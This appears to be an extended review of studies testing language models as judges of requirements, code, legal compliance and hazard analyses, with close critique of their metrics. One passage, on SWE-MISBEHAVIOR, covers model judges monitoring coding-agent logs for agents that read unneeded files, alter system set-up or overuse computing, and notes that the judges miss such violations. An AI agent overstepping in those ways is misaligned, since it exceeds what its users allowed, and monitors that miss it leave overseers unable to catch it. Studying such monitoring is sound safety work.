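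Labels based on formal rules don't need a vote. In *Exploring LLMs for Verifying Technical System Specifications Against Requirements*, Reinpold, Schieseck and colleagues (2024) wrote descriptions of workflows in a smart electricity grid and sets of requirements for them. They also built each workflow as a diagram in SysML, a modelling language for engineered systems, and wrote each requirement as a formal constraint. A conventional program checked the diagrams against the constraints, and its results became the labels. The researchers gave the language models only the English versions.

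One requirement, for example, is that the workflow must contain at least one action called "Set Optimization Horizon". The models had to identify which requirements the workflow violated and which did not apply to it. Reinpold and colleagues illustrate the second category with a rule that every battery needs its own smart meter, which doesn't apply to a household without a battery. If a model reported a violation there, the owner might buy a meter they don't need.

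They varied the complexity of the workflow, the number of violations, the number of requirements in a prompt, the prompt itself, the writing style and the model. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 1,944 runs in September and October 2024. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best. Each row of the table averages over all the other variables. False acceptance is the share of violated requirements that the model failed to report.

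| Condition | GPT-4o: precision | GPT-4o: false acceptance | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: precision | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: false acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 70% | 16% | 53% | 32% |
| Prompt with step-by-step instructions | 92% | 15% | 92% | 12% |
| Prompt with a worked example | 93% | 13% | 93% | 11% |
| 5 requirements per prompt | 93% | 9% | 94% | 6% |
| 20 requirements per prompt | 79% | 18% | 64% | 23% |
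| Simplest workflows | 76% | 13% | 68% | 16% |
| Most complex workflows | 93% | 19% | 87% | 23% |

Better prompts removed most of the false alarms but reduced GPT-4o's false acceptance rate much less. It was still 13% even with a worked example. A team that judged a prompt by engineers' complaints could miss this, since engineers notice false alarms but seldom hear about violations that the model passed.

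Both kinds of error increased when a prompt contained more requirements. Precision fell partly because a workflow had at most four violations whether the prompt listed five requirements or 20, so violations were a smaller share of the longer lists. This base-rate effect cannot explain the rise in false acceptance, which nearly quadrupled for Claude. Reinpold and colleagues suggest splitting a long list over several prompts, which takes little effort.

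The paper concludes that GPT-4o and Claude evaluated complex workflows better than simple ones. This conclusion rests on the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which rose because the models raised fewer false alarms. But they also missed more violations in the complex workflows, which makes them worse as a gate on safety requirements. The F1 range in the abstract, 79% to 94% for the two models, also leaves out Claude's score of 60% with the basic prompt.

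When Reinpold and colleagues rewrote the workflows in a more conversational style, GPT-4o's precision fell from 91% to 78%, although the model missed slightly fewer violations.

These workflows are easier to check than the alarm design. A model can settle most of the example requirements by finding an action or an input type in a short text. It would have to connect a polling interval with a two-miss rule and work out the worst case to reject the alarm design. Error rates of 10% to 20% on the simpler task suggest that the same models would have done worse on designs like the alarm. Newer models may do better, because changing the model can make a large difference. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o reported 84% of the violations, compared with 4% for GPT-3.5-turbo.

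Real industrial documents are harder to test on, because few of them come with labels. In *Natural Language Inference for Consistency Checking in Requirements Engineering*, Volkenandt and Rumpe used language models to generate paraphrased and contradictory versions of real German requirements from the car industry. This gave them more than 21,000 pairs in which one requirement is known to follow from the other, contradict it, or do neither. The method is a practical way to combine industrial wording with reliable labels, but a contradiction that a model writes on request may be easier to spot than one that two departments create by accident. The pairs are also evenly divided among the three relations, so a judge's precision on them would overstate its precision on a project where contradictions are rare.

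Suppliers have to compare requirements with a design on a larger scale when a customer sends a request for proposal. In *Using LLMs to Accelerate SysML Model Requirements Gap Analysis*, Hetherington, Paugh and Ahern (2025) set out to test whether language models can speed up checking a large set of customer requirements against a SysML model of the supplier's existing product. They describe this task as common and laborious, and expect some of the requirements to be poorly structured, unlike the workflow requirements of Reinpold and colleagues.

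### Does the code do what was asked?

Programs with known bugs provide a third source of labels. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Haolin Jin and Huaming Chen used more than 700 short Python tasks from three public collections, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Each task has a description in English, a reference solution that they labelled correct, and a version with a bug. They gave a model the description and one of the two programs, without any tests, and had it judge whether the program met the requirement. Because every task has both versions, they could measure false acceptance and false rejection on the same requirements.

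They used three prompts. The direct prompt asked only for "yes" or "no". The second also asked for a short explanation. The full prompt asked for a verdict, an explanation if the verdict was "no", and a corrected program. The table gives the results on the 164 HumanEval tasks, with false acceptance before the slash and false rejection after it.

| Model | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
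|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4% / 26.2% | 0% / 58.5% | 0% / 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.5% / 25.6% | 7.3% / 23.2% | 5.5% / 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.4% / 26.2% | 1.2% / 34.1% | 0.6% / 36.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1% / 57.3% | 6.7% / 86.6% | 6.1% / 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 6.7% / 35.9% | 14.6% / 31.1% | 4.9% / 48.8% |

With the full prompt, GPT-4o rejected nearly three quarters of the correct programs. It accepted no buggy ones, but it had accepted only four with the direct prompt. At these rates, if 50 of 1,000 programs were buggy, switching from the direct to the full prompt would stop about one more buggy program and reject about 450 more correct ones.

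The other models' judgements changed less, and not always in the same direction. Asking Mistral for an explanation made it more lenient. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025 and the newest of the five, became somewhat stricter on HumanEval. On MBPP, it rejected 58.5% of the correct programs with the direct prompt and 62.3% with the full one. Every model's false rejection rate on HumanEval was higher with the full prompt than with the direct one, but only GPT-4o's nearly tripled.

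Reinpold and colleagues found that reasoning can help a model judge, since their step-by-step prompt raised precision for both of the better models. The order of the reply may explain why the results of these code tests differed. A language model writes from beginning to end, and in these tests it had to give its verdict before the explanation, so the explanation could not improve the verdict. Only the instruction to explain and fix could influence it, and a request for a fix may suggest that the code is faulty.

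An earlier experiment by the same researchers, reported in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025), fits this account. One prompt dropped the request for a fix and asked the model to summarise what the program should do, describe what the code did, and compare the two. GPT-4o's false rejection rate on HumanEval fell from 47.6% with the direct prompt to 14.6% with this one. A similar prompt, which had the model list the program's obligations and check the code against each one, lowered the rate to 28.0% on HumanEval but raised it from 36.3% to 51.7% on MBPP. However, the experiment tested only correct programs, so a prompt that made the model accept everything would have received a perfect score. It is therefore not clear that either prompt produced a better judge.

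The two papers also report different false rejection rates for GPT-4o on HumanEval with the direct prompt, 47.6% in the 2025 paper and 26.2% in the 2026 paper. According to the later paper, small changes in wording, or a provider's updates to a hosted model, can shift such rates. Both papers report a higher rate with the full prompt than with the direct prompt, so that increase is better supported than any single percentage.

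Claude Sonnet 4.5, tested in the 2026 paper, rejected more correct programs than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tested in the 2025 paper, for every combination of prompt and collection. This is weak evidence that Claude became stricter, because GPT-4o's results also changed considerably between the papers, but it is a reason not to assume that the next model will reject fewer correct programs. Testing the models released in 2026 would show whether they have the same problem.

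### What the models claimed was wrong

The researchers sorted the explanations for 4,190 false rejections by the main fault that each one claimed. Four kinds made up 87.2% of them:

| Claimed fault | Share | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Logic error | 48.2% | Called the algorithm wrong or incomplete, often without an input that would show it |
| Added requirement | 14.1% | Rejected the program for breaking a rule that the description did not contain |
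| Boundary error | 13.2% | Claimed, for instance, that "<" should have been "≤" |
| Misread specification | 11.7% | Misunderstood or overlooked part of the description |

Complaints about style, speed or rounding were rare, so telling the model to ignore style would not reduce false rejections much. The paper suggests requiring each rejection to cite the clause that the program violates and give an input for which it returns the wrong output. An engineer can run that input in seconds, but if the model claims only that the logic is faulty, she has to review the whole program to check the claim.

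Some explanations contradicted their own verdicts. GPT-4o, which was used to compare the two, found 61 contradictions in its own replies and 147 in those of Gemini 2.0 Flash. In these replies, GPT-4o usually wrote "no" and then described a program that met the requirement, while Gemini usually wrote "yes" and then described a defect. A pipeline that reads only the verdict field would accept the program Gemini had judged and discard the warning. Checking for such contradictions is therefore a sensible addition to a gate.

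Models also sometimes gave a doubtful diagnosis when they correctly rejected a buggy program. Their explanations matched the labelled symptom, such as incorrect output, in at least 91% of these cases for every model and collection, but matched the labelled type of bug in only 38% to 75%. The lower figures may overstate the problem. In the paper's example, a loop that counts the digits of a number stops at 12 when it should stop at 0. The model described the bug as missing logic, whereas the label was "value misuse", but it identified the faulty stopping condition and gave the correct one, so an engineer could have fixed the program from its explanation.

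### Were some of the rejections right?

All these rates assume that the reference solutions are correct. Suppose a task asks for a function that returns the average of a list of numbers, and the reference solution divides the sum by the length, which crashes on an empty list. A model that rejects this solution has either added a requirement or found a real gap, depending on how one reads the description. The most useful reply would be that the requirement is unclear, but the prompts allow only "yes" or "no".

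*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* acknowledges that a reference solution may be only one of several valid readings of a description, and that weak tests may let a faulty program count as correct. The results give this objection some support. With the direct prompt, all five models rejected more correct programs on MBPP than on HumanEval. MBPP tasks are often a single sentence, while HumanEval descriptions usually include example inputs and outputs, so MBPP descriptions leave more open to interpretation.

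However, doubtful labels cannot explain most of the effect of the prompt. The programs and labels were the same for both prompts, yet GPT-4o rejected 43 of the HumanEval solutions with the direct prompt and 120 with the full one. Suppose that one reference solution in ten broke its description, and that GPT-4o caught every one. This would justify 16 rejections, which is more than a third of the 43 but leaves over 100 of the 120 unexplained. The false rejection rates for the direct prompt are therefore probably too high by an unknown amount, but the increase with the full prompt is mostly real.

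Running the code is a stronger check. The paper introduces a filter for cases where the judge rejects a program and supplies a fix. The filter runs the original and the fixed program on the collection's own tests and on further tests that GPT-4o generates from the description.

If both programs pass and behave alike, the fix was unnecessary and the filter changes the verdict to "yes". It does the same if the original passes and the fix fails, because the fix has broken a working program. If the original fails and the fix passes, the rejection stands. If both fail, the filter returns to the collection's own tests, shows the judge the ones that failed and lets it try again up to twice. If that doesn't resolve the case, the rejection stands.

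The filter cut the five models' average false rejection rate from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. These figures come from a new run with the full prompt, so the starting rates differ slightly from those in the table above. The filter overturned about two thirds of GPT-4o's false rejections on HumanEval, lowering its rate from 70.7% to 23.2%.

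This is further evidence against the objection, but its strength varies by case. When the original and the fix behaved alike, the model had rejected the program without finding any difference that the tests could detect. If the fix failed the tests, though, it may have followed another reasonable reading of the description. The collection's tests follow the reference solution's reading, so the filter will tend to favour the label when the meaning of the description is disputed.

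Using those tests also makes the filter look better than it would be in many projects. A team that already has good tests for a program can run them and learn most of what it would learn from a model judge. The judge is most useful where such tests are missing, and there the filter would have only tests generated by a language model. Even with the collections' own tests, the filter let a few more bugs through, raising average false acceptance from 3.7% to 4.6% on HumanEval and from 14.5% to 16.5% on QuixBugs, where the tests are often shallow. These increases are modest given that the filter removed more than half of the false rejections, though a safety team might not accept them.

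The filter also needs something to run. The alarm design exists only as text, so someone would have to turn its polling rule into a simulation before the filter could check it. For code, a team can still use the main idea, which is that a rejection should come with a change whose effect an ordinary program can test.

### Judging a long record of work

Each program in these tests is a short function. A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands by itself, and a team that uses one may want a judge to read the log of everything it did. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares the verdicts of three models on 200 such runs with the majority votes of three human labellers. The table gives raw agreement, with kappa in brackets.

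| Question about the agent | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it read the files it needed, and no others? | 96.5% (0.85) | 85.0% (0.08) | 85.0% (−0.01) |
| Did it do what the user asked? | 72.0% (0.37) | 68.5% (−0.12) | 70.5% (−0.03) |
| Did it leave the system's set-up alone? | 92.5% (−0.01) | 98.0% (−0.01) | 74.0% (−0.01) |
| Did it use a reasonable amount of computing? | 93.5% (−0.02) | 98.0% (−0.01) | 48.0% (0.01) |

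Gemini did very well when it could compare the log with a list of files. All three models had more trouble deciding whether the agent had done what the user asked. Do and colleagues attribute this to having to follow every action and work out whether the combined result satisfies the request. A later command can undo an earlier edit, for example, so finding the right edit in the log does not show that the final program contains it.

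On the models' reasoning more generally, they found that most disagreements with the annotators came from exceptionally long logs. This fits the explanation, but they did not repeat the test with shorter logs, and longer logs may come from harder tasks. Annotators can also lose track of a long log, so some of their labels may be wrong.

The results for system set-up are more worrying than an agreement of 98% suggests, because Claude missed every violation that the annotators found, although there were at most three. As Do and colleagues note, a low kappa is partly to be expected because violations were rare in much of the data. But kappa here was below zero, and with so few violations and only four disagreements in 200 runs, that is possible only if Claude and the annotators never flagged the same run.

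Do and colleagues chose Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the three, to judge all four questions in their main benchmark. That choice is well supported for the question about files, but their figures on how often agents failed to do what the user asked are less certain, because the judge's verdicts differed from people's in more than a quarter of the sampled runs.

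## Tests on labelled data: laws, regulations and standards

In the tests on short programs, the researchers gave the judging component the one description that the code had to meet. A company that wants to know whether its product is legal has hundreds of pages of law to check. Most of those pages don't concern the product, and the few sentences that do may depend on definitions elsewhere.

### From a law to a verdict

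Suppose a networked factory alarm has to comply with the Cyber Resilience Act, including the clause that forbids "known exploitable vulnerabilities". The judging component must find the provisions that apply to the alarm, interpret each one, gather evidence from the alarm's documents and code, and decide whether the evidence satisfies the provision. It must also record a trace of which words of the law it compared with which part of the product, and why it reached its verdict.

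A mistake at any of these steps can produce a confident wrong verdict. The component may count only flaws listed in a public database as "known" and miss one that a customer reported to the maker last week. It may apply the right definition but check the list of software libraries from the previous release. It may correctly detect that the maker has fixed only three of four vulnerabilities but still label the product compliant. If the trace leaves out the release number or the version of the law, a reviewer will struggle to find any of these mistakes.

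A missed provision is even harder to notice. An engineer can read and dispute an entry that wrongly marks the vulnerability clause as satisfied, but if the component never finds the clause, the report has no entry for her to check. Fifty correct verdicts on other clauses make the report look complete. To notice the gap, she would need her own list of applicable clauses, and she was using the component to produce that list.

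### Finding the provisions that matter

*An Empirical Study on LLM-based Classification of Requirements-related Provisions in Food-safety Regulations* (Hassani, Sabetzadeh and Amyot, 2025) tested how well models find provisions relevant to software. The study's industrial partner makes temperature monitors for restaurants and supermarkets, and wanted to know which food-safety rules its software should help customers meet. The rules seldom mention software, but a temperature limit may mean the system needs a sensor, and a labelling rule may mean it must store certain data. Hassani and colleagues estimate that only about a quarter of the paragraphs in the main Canadian regulations matter for software.

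Outside annotators labelled 400 Canadian and US provisions, of which 224 were relevant. After fine-tuning (further training on labelled examples), GPT-4o found 87% of the relevant provisions with a precision of 89%. With five examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning, it found 97%, but its precision was only 65%.

Both precisions would be lower in practice, because relevant provisions would be rarer than in the test set, where they made up more than half. If the error rates stayed the same on 1,000 paragraphs, 250 of them relevant, the fine-tuned model would select about 320 and miss 33 relevant ones. The model given five examples would miss only about eight but select about 740, so an engineer could skip only about a quarter of the paragraphs. Hassani and colleagues argue that missing fewer relevant provisions usually matters more than selecting fewer irrelevant ones. They chose the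 five examples after studying hundreds of provisions, and they warn that a team new to the subject might choose worse ones.

### Gathering the evidence

Sentences in legal texts often make little sense on their own. *Rethinking Legal Compliance Automation* (Hassani, Sabetzadeh and colleagues, 2024) checked data processing agreements against the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. These contracts set out what one organisation may do with personal data it handles for another. One rule requires the agreement to list the types of personal data involved.

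One agreement contains the line "Ordinary contact information on relevant employees from the Data Controller". Given only this line, GPT-4 Turbo could not determine whether the line met the rule. Given the surrounding paragraph as well, which introduces a list of the data types, it answered correctly. Across the test, the wider context raised accuracy from 41% to 81% for GPT-4 Turbo, from 30% to 63% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 33% to 69% for Mixtral, an open-weight model. These are preliminary results from early 2024 on part of the test data, but all three models improved by more than 30 points, so context very probably matters.

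A paragraph may still be too little context. A provision may apply only to organisations that meet the conditions in "subsection (3)", or it may use a term defined many pages earlier. Giving the model the whole document would include these passages, but Hassani and colleagues warn that too much text can obscure the relevant details.

Older methods can also do well on this task. *NLP-based Automated Compliance Checking of Data Processing Agreements against GDPR*, a 2022 paper, describes a checker that uses no generative model. The researchers worked with lawyers to rewrite the GDPR's provisions as "shall" requirements, then encoded them by hand in a form that software could compare with an agreement. On 30 real agreements, the checker achieved 84.6% accuracy, 89.1% precision and 82.4% recall. The tests differ too much to rank the checker against GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo's clearer advantage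 is that it needs much less manual work when the law changes.

Much of the evidence about whether code breaks the law may lie outside the code. For example, an app may read a phone's device identifier to protect an account or to track the phone's owner without consent, and the line of code is the same in both cases. For *GDPR-Bench-Android*, Ran, Zhang and Tang (2025) collected 1,951 labelled GDPR violations from 15 open-source Android projects and tested whether different methods could identify which article of the law each piece of code violated. The table shows how often each method's first answer was correct.

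| Method | Whole file | Single lines |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.9% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o with retrieved articles and examples | 7.3% | 56.9% |
| GPT-4o as an agent with search tools | 17.4% | 50.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.2% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.7% | 61.6% |
| Hand-written rules | 9.8% | 1.9% |

The models did much better when someone had already located the suspicious line. In a real audit, nobody has done this beforehand, so the results for whole files better indicate how the models would perform. Letting GPT-4o search the code and look up articles improved whole-file results the most, but its first answer was still wrong more than 80% of the time.

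The benchmark cannot measure how often a model would wrongly flag compliant code, because every example contains a violation. More than half of the violations come from one program for controlling other people's phones remotely. Ran and colleagues chose such programs because their violations are clear, so the results may not apply to an ordinary shopping app with a badly worded consent screen.

### The Volvo Penta system

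Volvo Penta makes engines and power systems for boats and industrial machines. Its engineers go through each relevant standard clause by clause and record a conclusion, such as a maximum battery voltage or a note that the clause does not apply. *An NLP-based System for Automated Compliance Analysis and Requirement Classification* (Ding and Lindén, 2025) describes a system built with the company to do the first pass of this review.

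The system splits a standard into sections and marks introductory material as non-binding. For each section, it retrieves up to three passages from the product description that are closest in meaning, and checks for 226 technical terms. A language model then determines whether the section states a requirement, based on words such as "shall" and "must", and whether that requirement applies to the product, and gives its reasons. An engineer can override the verdict, and the system stores the correction alongside the original. The system identifies the product's obligations but doesn't assess whether the finished product meets them.

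Ding and Lindén tested 16 pairings of a search model with a language model on EN 1175, a European standard for the electrical safety of industrial trucks. Senior compliance engineers had already gone through its 256 sections for one electric propulsion project and found that 138 applied. The pairing that missed the fewest of these 138 used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025.

In a representative run, this version found 131 of the 138 applicable sections but wrongly flagged 48 of the other 118, or 41%. In each of five repeat runs, it missed seven to nine applicable sections. These results may slightly overstate its performance, because the researchers chose the best pairing using the same sections they tested it on.

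The thesis emphasises the F2 score, which combines precision and recall but gives recall more weight. The system averaged 0.889, but a program that marked every section as applicable would score 0.854 on this data and save nobody any reading. For a filter, the share of dismissed sections that were dismissed wrongly is a more useful measure than F2. In the representative run, seven of the 77 sections the system dismissed did apply, so an engineer who trusted it would have skipped seven sections she needed to read.

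Most of the errors were about which company a requirement applied to. EN 1175 covers a whole truck, but Volvo Penta supplies only part of it, so some clauses apply to the truck's manufacturer instead. The model often could not identify these clauses because the project description lacked the detail. This caused all 48 wrong flags and five of the seven misses. In the other two misses, the model failed to recognise that the section stated a requirement. A better model might fix those two, but fixing the rest requires better information about the product.

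Ding and Lindén interviewed six project managers, engineers and compliance specialists, who all said they would use the system with human oversight. One systems engineer considered some of the model's written conclusions better than the engineer's own, and a compliance engineer estimated that it could cut the time needed by 30%. None would let it make the final decision. All six named a missed requirement as the most serious risk, and one project manager said the whole filtering approach fails if a dismissed clause turns out to be relevant. By that standard, the tested version is not ready to act as a filter. But another manager pointed out that the tool creates "double work" if engineers have to check every section again.

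A simple rule elsewhere in the pipeline could cause worse misses than the language model. The system treats sections with words like "Annex" in the title as non-binding and labels them "not a requirement" without consulting the model. The Cyber Resilience Act's clause on exploitable vulnerabilities is in an annex, so a team that reused this rule for that law would wrongly dismiss the clause, and testing on EN 1175 alone would not reveal the error.

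### What retrieval improves

Retrieval chooses which text to put in the model's prompt. The usual method converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings, and then picks the passages whose embeddings are closest to the query's. Volvo Penta's system uses this method to find product descriptions for a clause, and Ran and colleagues used it to find GDPR articles and similar code.

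In the test by Ran and colleagues, retrieval nearly doubled GPT-4o's score on whole files, but from a very low base, and it did not help on single lines. The gain on files is doubtful because retrieval searched a collection that included all the benchmark's labelled violations, so it could have given the model the answer to the item under test.

At Volvo Penta, the choice of language model mattered more than the choice of search model. Across four search models, the system found 94.2% to 94.9% of applicable sections with Claude and 67.4% to 74.6% with GPT-4o mini. However, this system keeps every section of the standard in its list even when the search finds no matching product text, so a bad search cannot remove a section from the list. If a system shows the model only the provisions it retrieves, a bad search can leave out applicable ones, so its developers should first measure how many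 the search misses.

Similarity is also an imperfect guide to legal relevance. Hassani and colleagues (2024) give the example of an agreement that names Sefer University as "the Company" and then states that the Company acts as data controller. This meets a rule that the agreement must identify a controller, but the rule and the agreement share little wording and have a low similarity score.

Graph-based retrieval tries to solve this by storing the links between passages as well as the passages themselves. If a clause refers to subsection (3), or uses a term defined in another chapter, the software can follow the link even when the two passages look nothing alike. In *Method of Requirements Compliance Validation based on Graph RAG*, Čenys built such a graph from project documents and had a language model check a cybersecurity project's requirements against it. The method reached F1 scores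 of 0.85 for content, 0.97 for meaning and 0.90 for data. It tended to be cautious, and Čenys recommends it for choosing which requirements a person should review.

This is encouraging but indirect evidence for legal work, because the criteria came from ISO 29148, not a law. The scores are also for the whole method, so they don't show how much the graph contributed. A direct test would run the same model on the same regulation, first with plain retrieval and then with graph-based retrieval, and count the applicable provisions missed each time.

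### When the experts disagree

People agree well on whether a provision mentions temperature or labels. In the food-safety study by Hassani and colleagues, two annotators labelled some of the same provisions and disagreed only once. It is much harder to agree on whether a system complies with a law.

In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) measured this for the EU AI Act. They had a language model write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk AI systems, such as software for credit scoring or supervising exams. Each excerpt concerned one article of the Act, and the researchers steered about two thirds of them towards a violation. Each excerpt was then scored by three of six people with legal training, on a scale from 1 (very low probability of compliance) to 5 (very high).

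The three experts' agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but allows for more than two judges. Marino and colleagues call this moderate and too low for strong conclusions. The experts disagreed most in a case about risk management for a credit-scoring system, where they gave scores of 1, 5 and 5.

Some of the disagreement came from differences in strictness. One annotator scored consistently low and another consistently high, and without them the agreement would have been 0.786. The wording of the law probably contributed too. Article 15, one of the two articles with the most disagreement, requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Legislators often leave such terms open on purpose, because a precise limit could be out of date within a few years. Food-safety regulators avoid naming particular technologies for the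 same reason.

Marino and colleagues then gave the same task to ten models. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, coming within one point of the experts' median score on 113 of the 120 excerpts, with a weighted kappa of 0.863. GPT-5 was close behind at 0.849. The weakest, o3-mini, was far too lenient, scoring 54% of the excerpts above the experts' median and only 2% below it. Telling GPT-4o to be harsh and critical made it less lenient but worsened its other results.

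The figures 0.863 and 0.651 measure different kinds of agreement, so they don't show that Gemini judges compliance better than lawyers. The first measures the model's agreement with the median of three experts, which smooths out individual quirks, while the second measures the experts' agreement with one another. A fair comparison would score each expert against the median of the others. The test was also easier than real compliance work, because the researchers told the models which article to apply and each excerpt was short. Even so, the best models of 2025 were good at predicting what a small panel of legally trained people would say about a short document.

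### One verdict or a disputed reading

Three experts rated the credit-scoring excerpt 1, 5 and 5, so the median is 5. A model that rates it 1 therefore receives the largest possible error, even though one expert gave the same rating.

There are still good reasons to ask for a single verdict. A company must eventually ship the product or hold it back, so a release gate must return yes or no. Single verdicts are also easier to score. A component that is allowed to answer "disputed" can avoid mistakes by giving that answer whenever a case is hard, which leaves engineers to decide all the hard cases themselves.

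Some disagreements are just errors. Ran and colleagues label one line of code, which opens a phone's camera, as a violation of Article 32 of the GDPR because the code does not document the processing. But Article 32 is about security, and the duty to keep records of processing is in Article 30. Researchers in software engineering and privacy wrote the labels, and an expert in both technology and law checked them, but a lawyer could reasonably object to this one. A component that reported every such disagreement would make a mislabelled example look like a legal controversy.

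The argument for reporting a dispute is strongest when the law itself is unsettled. If the component outputs only "compliant" for the credit-scoring system, the company never learns that one expert in three thought compliance very unlikely, even though it will have to defend its reading to a regulator. For the factory alarm, a more useful answer would be "compliant if 'known' means publicly listed, non-compliant if it includes reports from customers". A lawyer can settle that question once and record the answer. The component can then give a single verdict under that interpretation, and the team can test it on labels that follow the same interpretation.

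This approach seems better than either alternative, but it depends on knowing which provisions are disputed, and asking one expert may not reveal that. Marino and colleagues let their annotators mark any excerpt they found difficult to score. Few used the option, even though their scores often differed.

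## Tests on labelled data: hazard analyses and safety arguments

An engineer reviewing a hazard analysis must decide whether the team has thought of every way the product could hurt someone. Unlike a company checking its product against a law, she has no set list of requirements to work through, and the worst hazard may be one that nobody wrote down. A safety argument can also fail by omission, when every sentence in it is true but an essential condition is missing.

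A hazard that a model names but the reference labels lack is also hard to score, because the model may be wrong or the experts may have missed it. Evaluators therefore need separate figures for the share of known hazards that a model finds and the share of its output that an engineer can use.

### Two ways to look for hazards

Car makers working to ISO 26262 carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment, or HARA. Engineers describe a malfunction, the driving situation in which it occurs and the people it could harm. They then rate severity, exposure and controllability. These ratings determine the integrity level, from ASIL A to ASIL D (the strictest), or QM if ordinary quality management is enough.

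Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the idea that accidents in complex systems often happen while every component works as designed. Engineers map which parts of the system control which others, and list the commands (control actions) each controller can give. For each action, they consider whether harm could follow if the controller fails to give it, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or too late. Each case that could lead to harm is called an unsafe control action, and the engineers write a constraint to prevent it.

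In the patient monitor, "raise the alarm" is a control action. Raising it 3 seconds after the monitor loses the signal is unsafe because it comes too late, even though the sensor, the polling and the alarm all work as designed.

### What models find and what engineers can use

The first experiments used ChatGPT and similar models in 2023. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023), a model suggested unsafe control actions and their causes for a simple water heater, and two analysts experienced in STPA sorted the answers into useful, incorrect and not useful. This measures how much of the output is usable but cannot show what the model left out.

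Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, applied ChatGPT to a car's emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. They found that ChatGPT might be too unreliable to use without human intervention, but that a carefully designed collaboration between ChatGPT and people might outperform human experts. Prompts written specifically for STPA made the results more pertinent, but ChatGPT's analyses also tended to be less comprehensive, so an analysis could be relevant and still incomplete.

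Work on cars followed, including a 2024 study by Nouri and colleagues on safety requirements for autonomous driving. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) credits such studies with showing that models could save effort, but notes that most concerned particular systems and none provided a large-scale test. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports high accuracy for a tool that automates parts of STPA, tested on real analyses by engineers and researchers. Agreement with an existing analysis is useful evidence, but it cannot show that a tool would notice a hazard missed by the people who wrote that analysis.

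*SAFARI* is a much larger test, with 3,000 cases from industrial HARA workshops, all about a car that produces drive force when it shouldn't. Two safety engineers reviewed each case and agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and a senior engineer settled the rest. Wu and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 of the cases, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The models first described the hazard, then rated the risk. Every prompt included three similar cases as examples, and one version of the prompt also told the model to write out its reasoning.

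On a scale from 0 to 1, every model scored above 0.95 with the plain prompt for naming who was at risk. But the best score for explaining how the malfunction led to harm in the given situation was only 0.20, which fits poorly with the paper's remark that models generally do well at describing hazardous events.

The scoring may be part of the problem. Another language model, Qwen3.6-Max, compared each description with the experts' version. Its scores correlated well with engineers' ratings on 180 outputs, but a judge can rank descriptions in the same order as engineers and still give them all lower scores. In one example, the paper criticises a model for omitting that the road ran downhill, although the paper's summary of the scenario doesn't mention a slope.

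The risk ratings are easier to interpret. Wu and colleagues calculated the F1 score for each integrity level and averaged the results, so rare levels counted as much as common ones. GPT-5.5 had the best average, 0.261. A simple program that rated each case from a few fields, such as the speeds and the type of road user, scored 0.171 and beat five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. On controllability alone, it beat 13 of them.

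The most dangerous error is to rate a real risk as QM, because the team then writes no special safety requirements for it. This is a form of false acceptance. Across the nine models, the error occurred for 14.9% of the risks that experts had rated ASIL A, B or C, and for 41.0% when the models wrote out their reasoning. For ASIL C, the highest level in the data, the rate rose from 10.8% to 39.2%.

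A model can become more accurate overall while dismissing more real risks, because QM is a common label in the data and choosing it more often can raise accuracy. With written reasoning, one of the Qwen models got 53.3% of integrity levels right, up from 23.7% and the best result of any model.

Models also overestimate risk. In one case, a car is slowing from 40 km/h with a pedestrian or cyclist crossing 33 metres ahead. The experts judged that the driver could easily avoid a collision and rated the risk ASIL B. A model gave the same exposure and severity ratings but rated the situation barely controllable, which raised the level to ASIL D. The team would spend extra time and money because of this error, but the hazard would still receive attention.

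The models are from 2026, so the weakness is current, at least for this malfunction. The ratings are the more worrying part for a judging component, because a team can easily miss a single letter in a table of several hundred hazards.

### A form that the model must complete

A program can reduce omissions by giving the model blanks to fill in. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes an STPA tool that creates an empty entry for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action. The model must either describe the danger or explain why the entry does not apply, so it cannot skip questions such as whether an alarm might come too late.

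But the model also writes the list of controllers and actions, with no form to fill in. If the list omits a nurse's ability to silence the alarm, the tool creates no entries for silencing it, and the table still looks complete. An engineer checking the table should therefore start with the list of controllers. The output also takes a lot of reading, since runs with models from five vendors produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system.

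Tetteh and colleagues also used the tool to analyse tools of its own kind. This produced 29 principles, such as logging every model call and blocking distribution of a report while it has unresolved errors. When a pair of Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4, analysed the tool's design, their output covered 18 of the 21 principles about the content of an analysis and all eight about the surrounding software. A weaker pair covered 12 and three, respectively.

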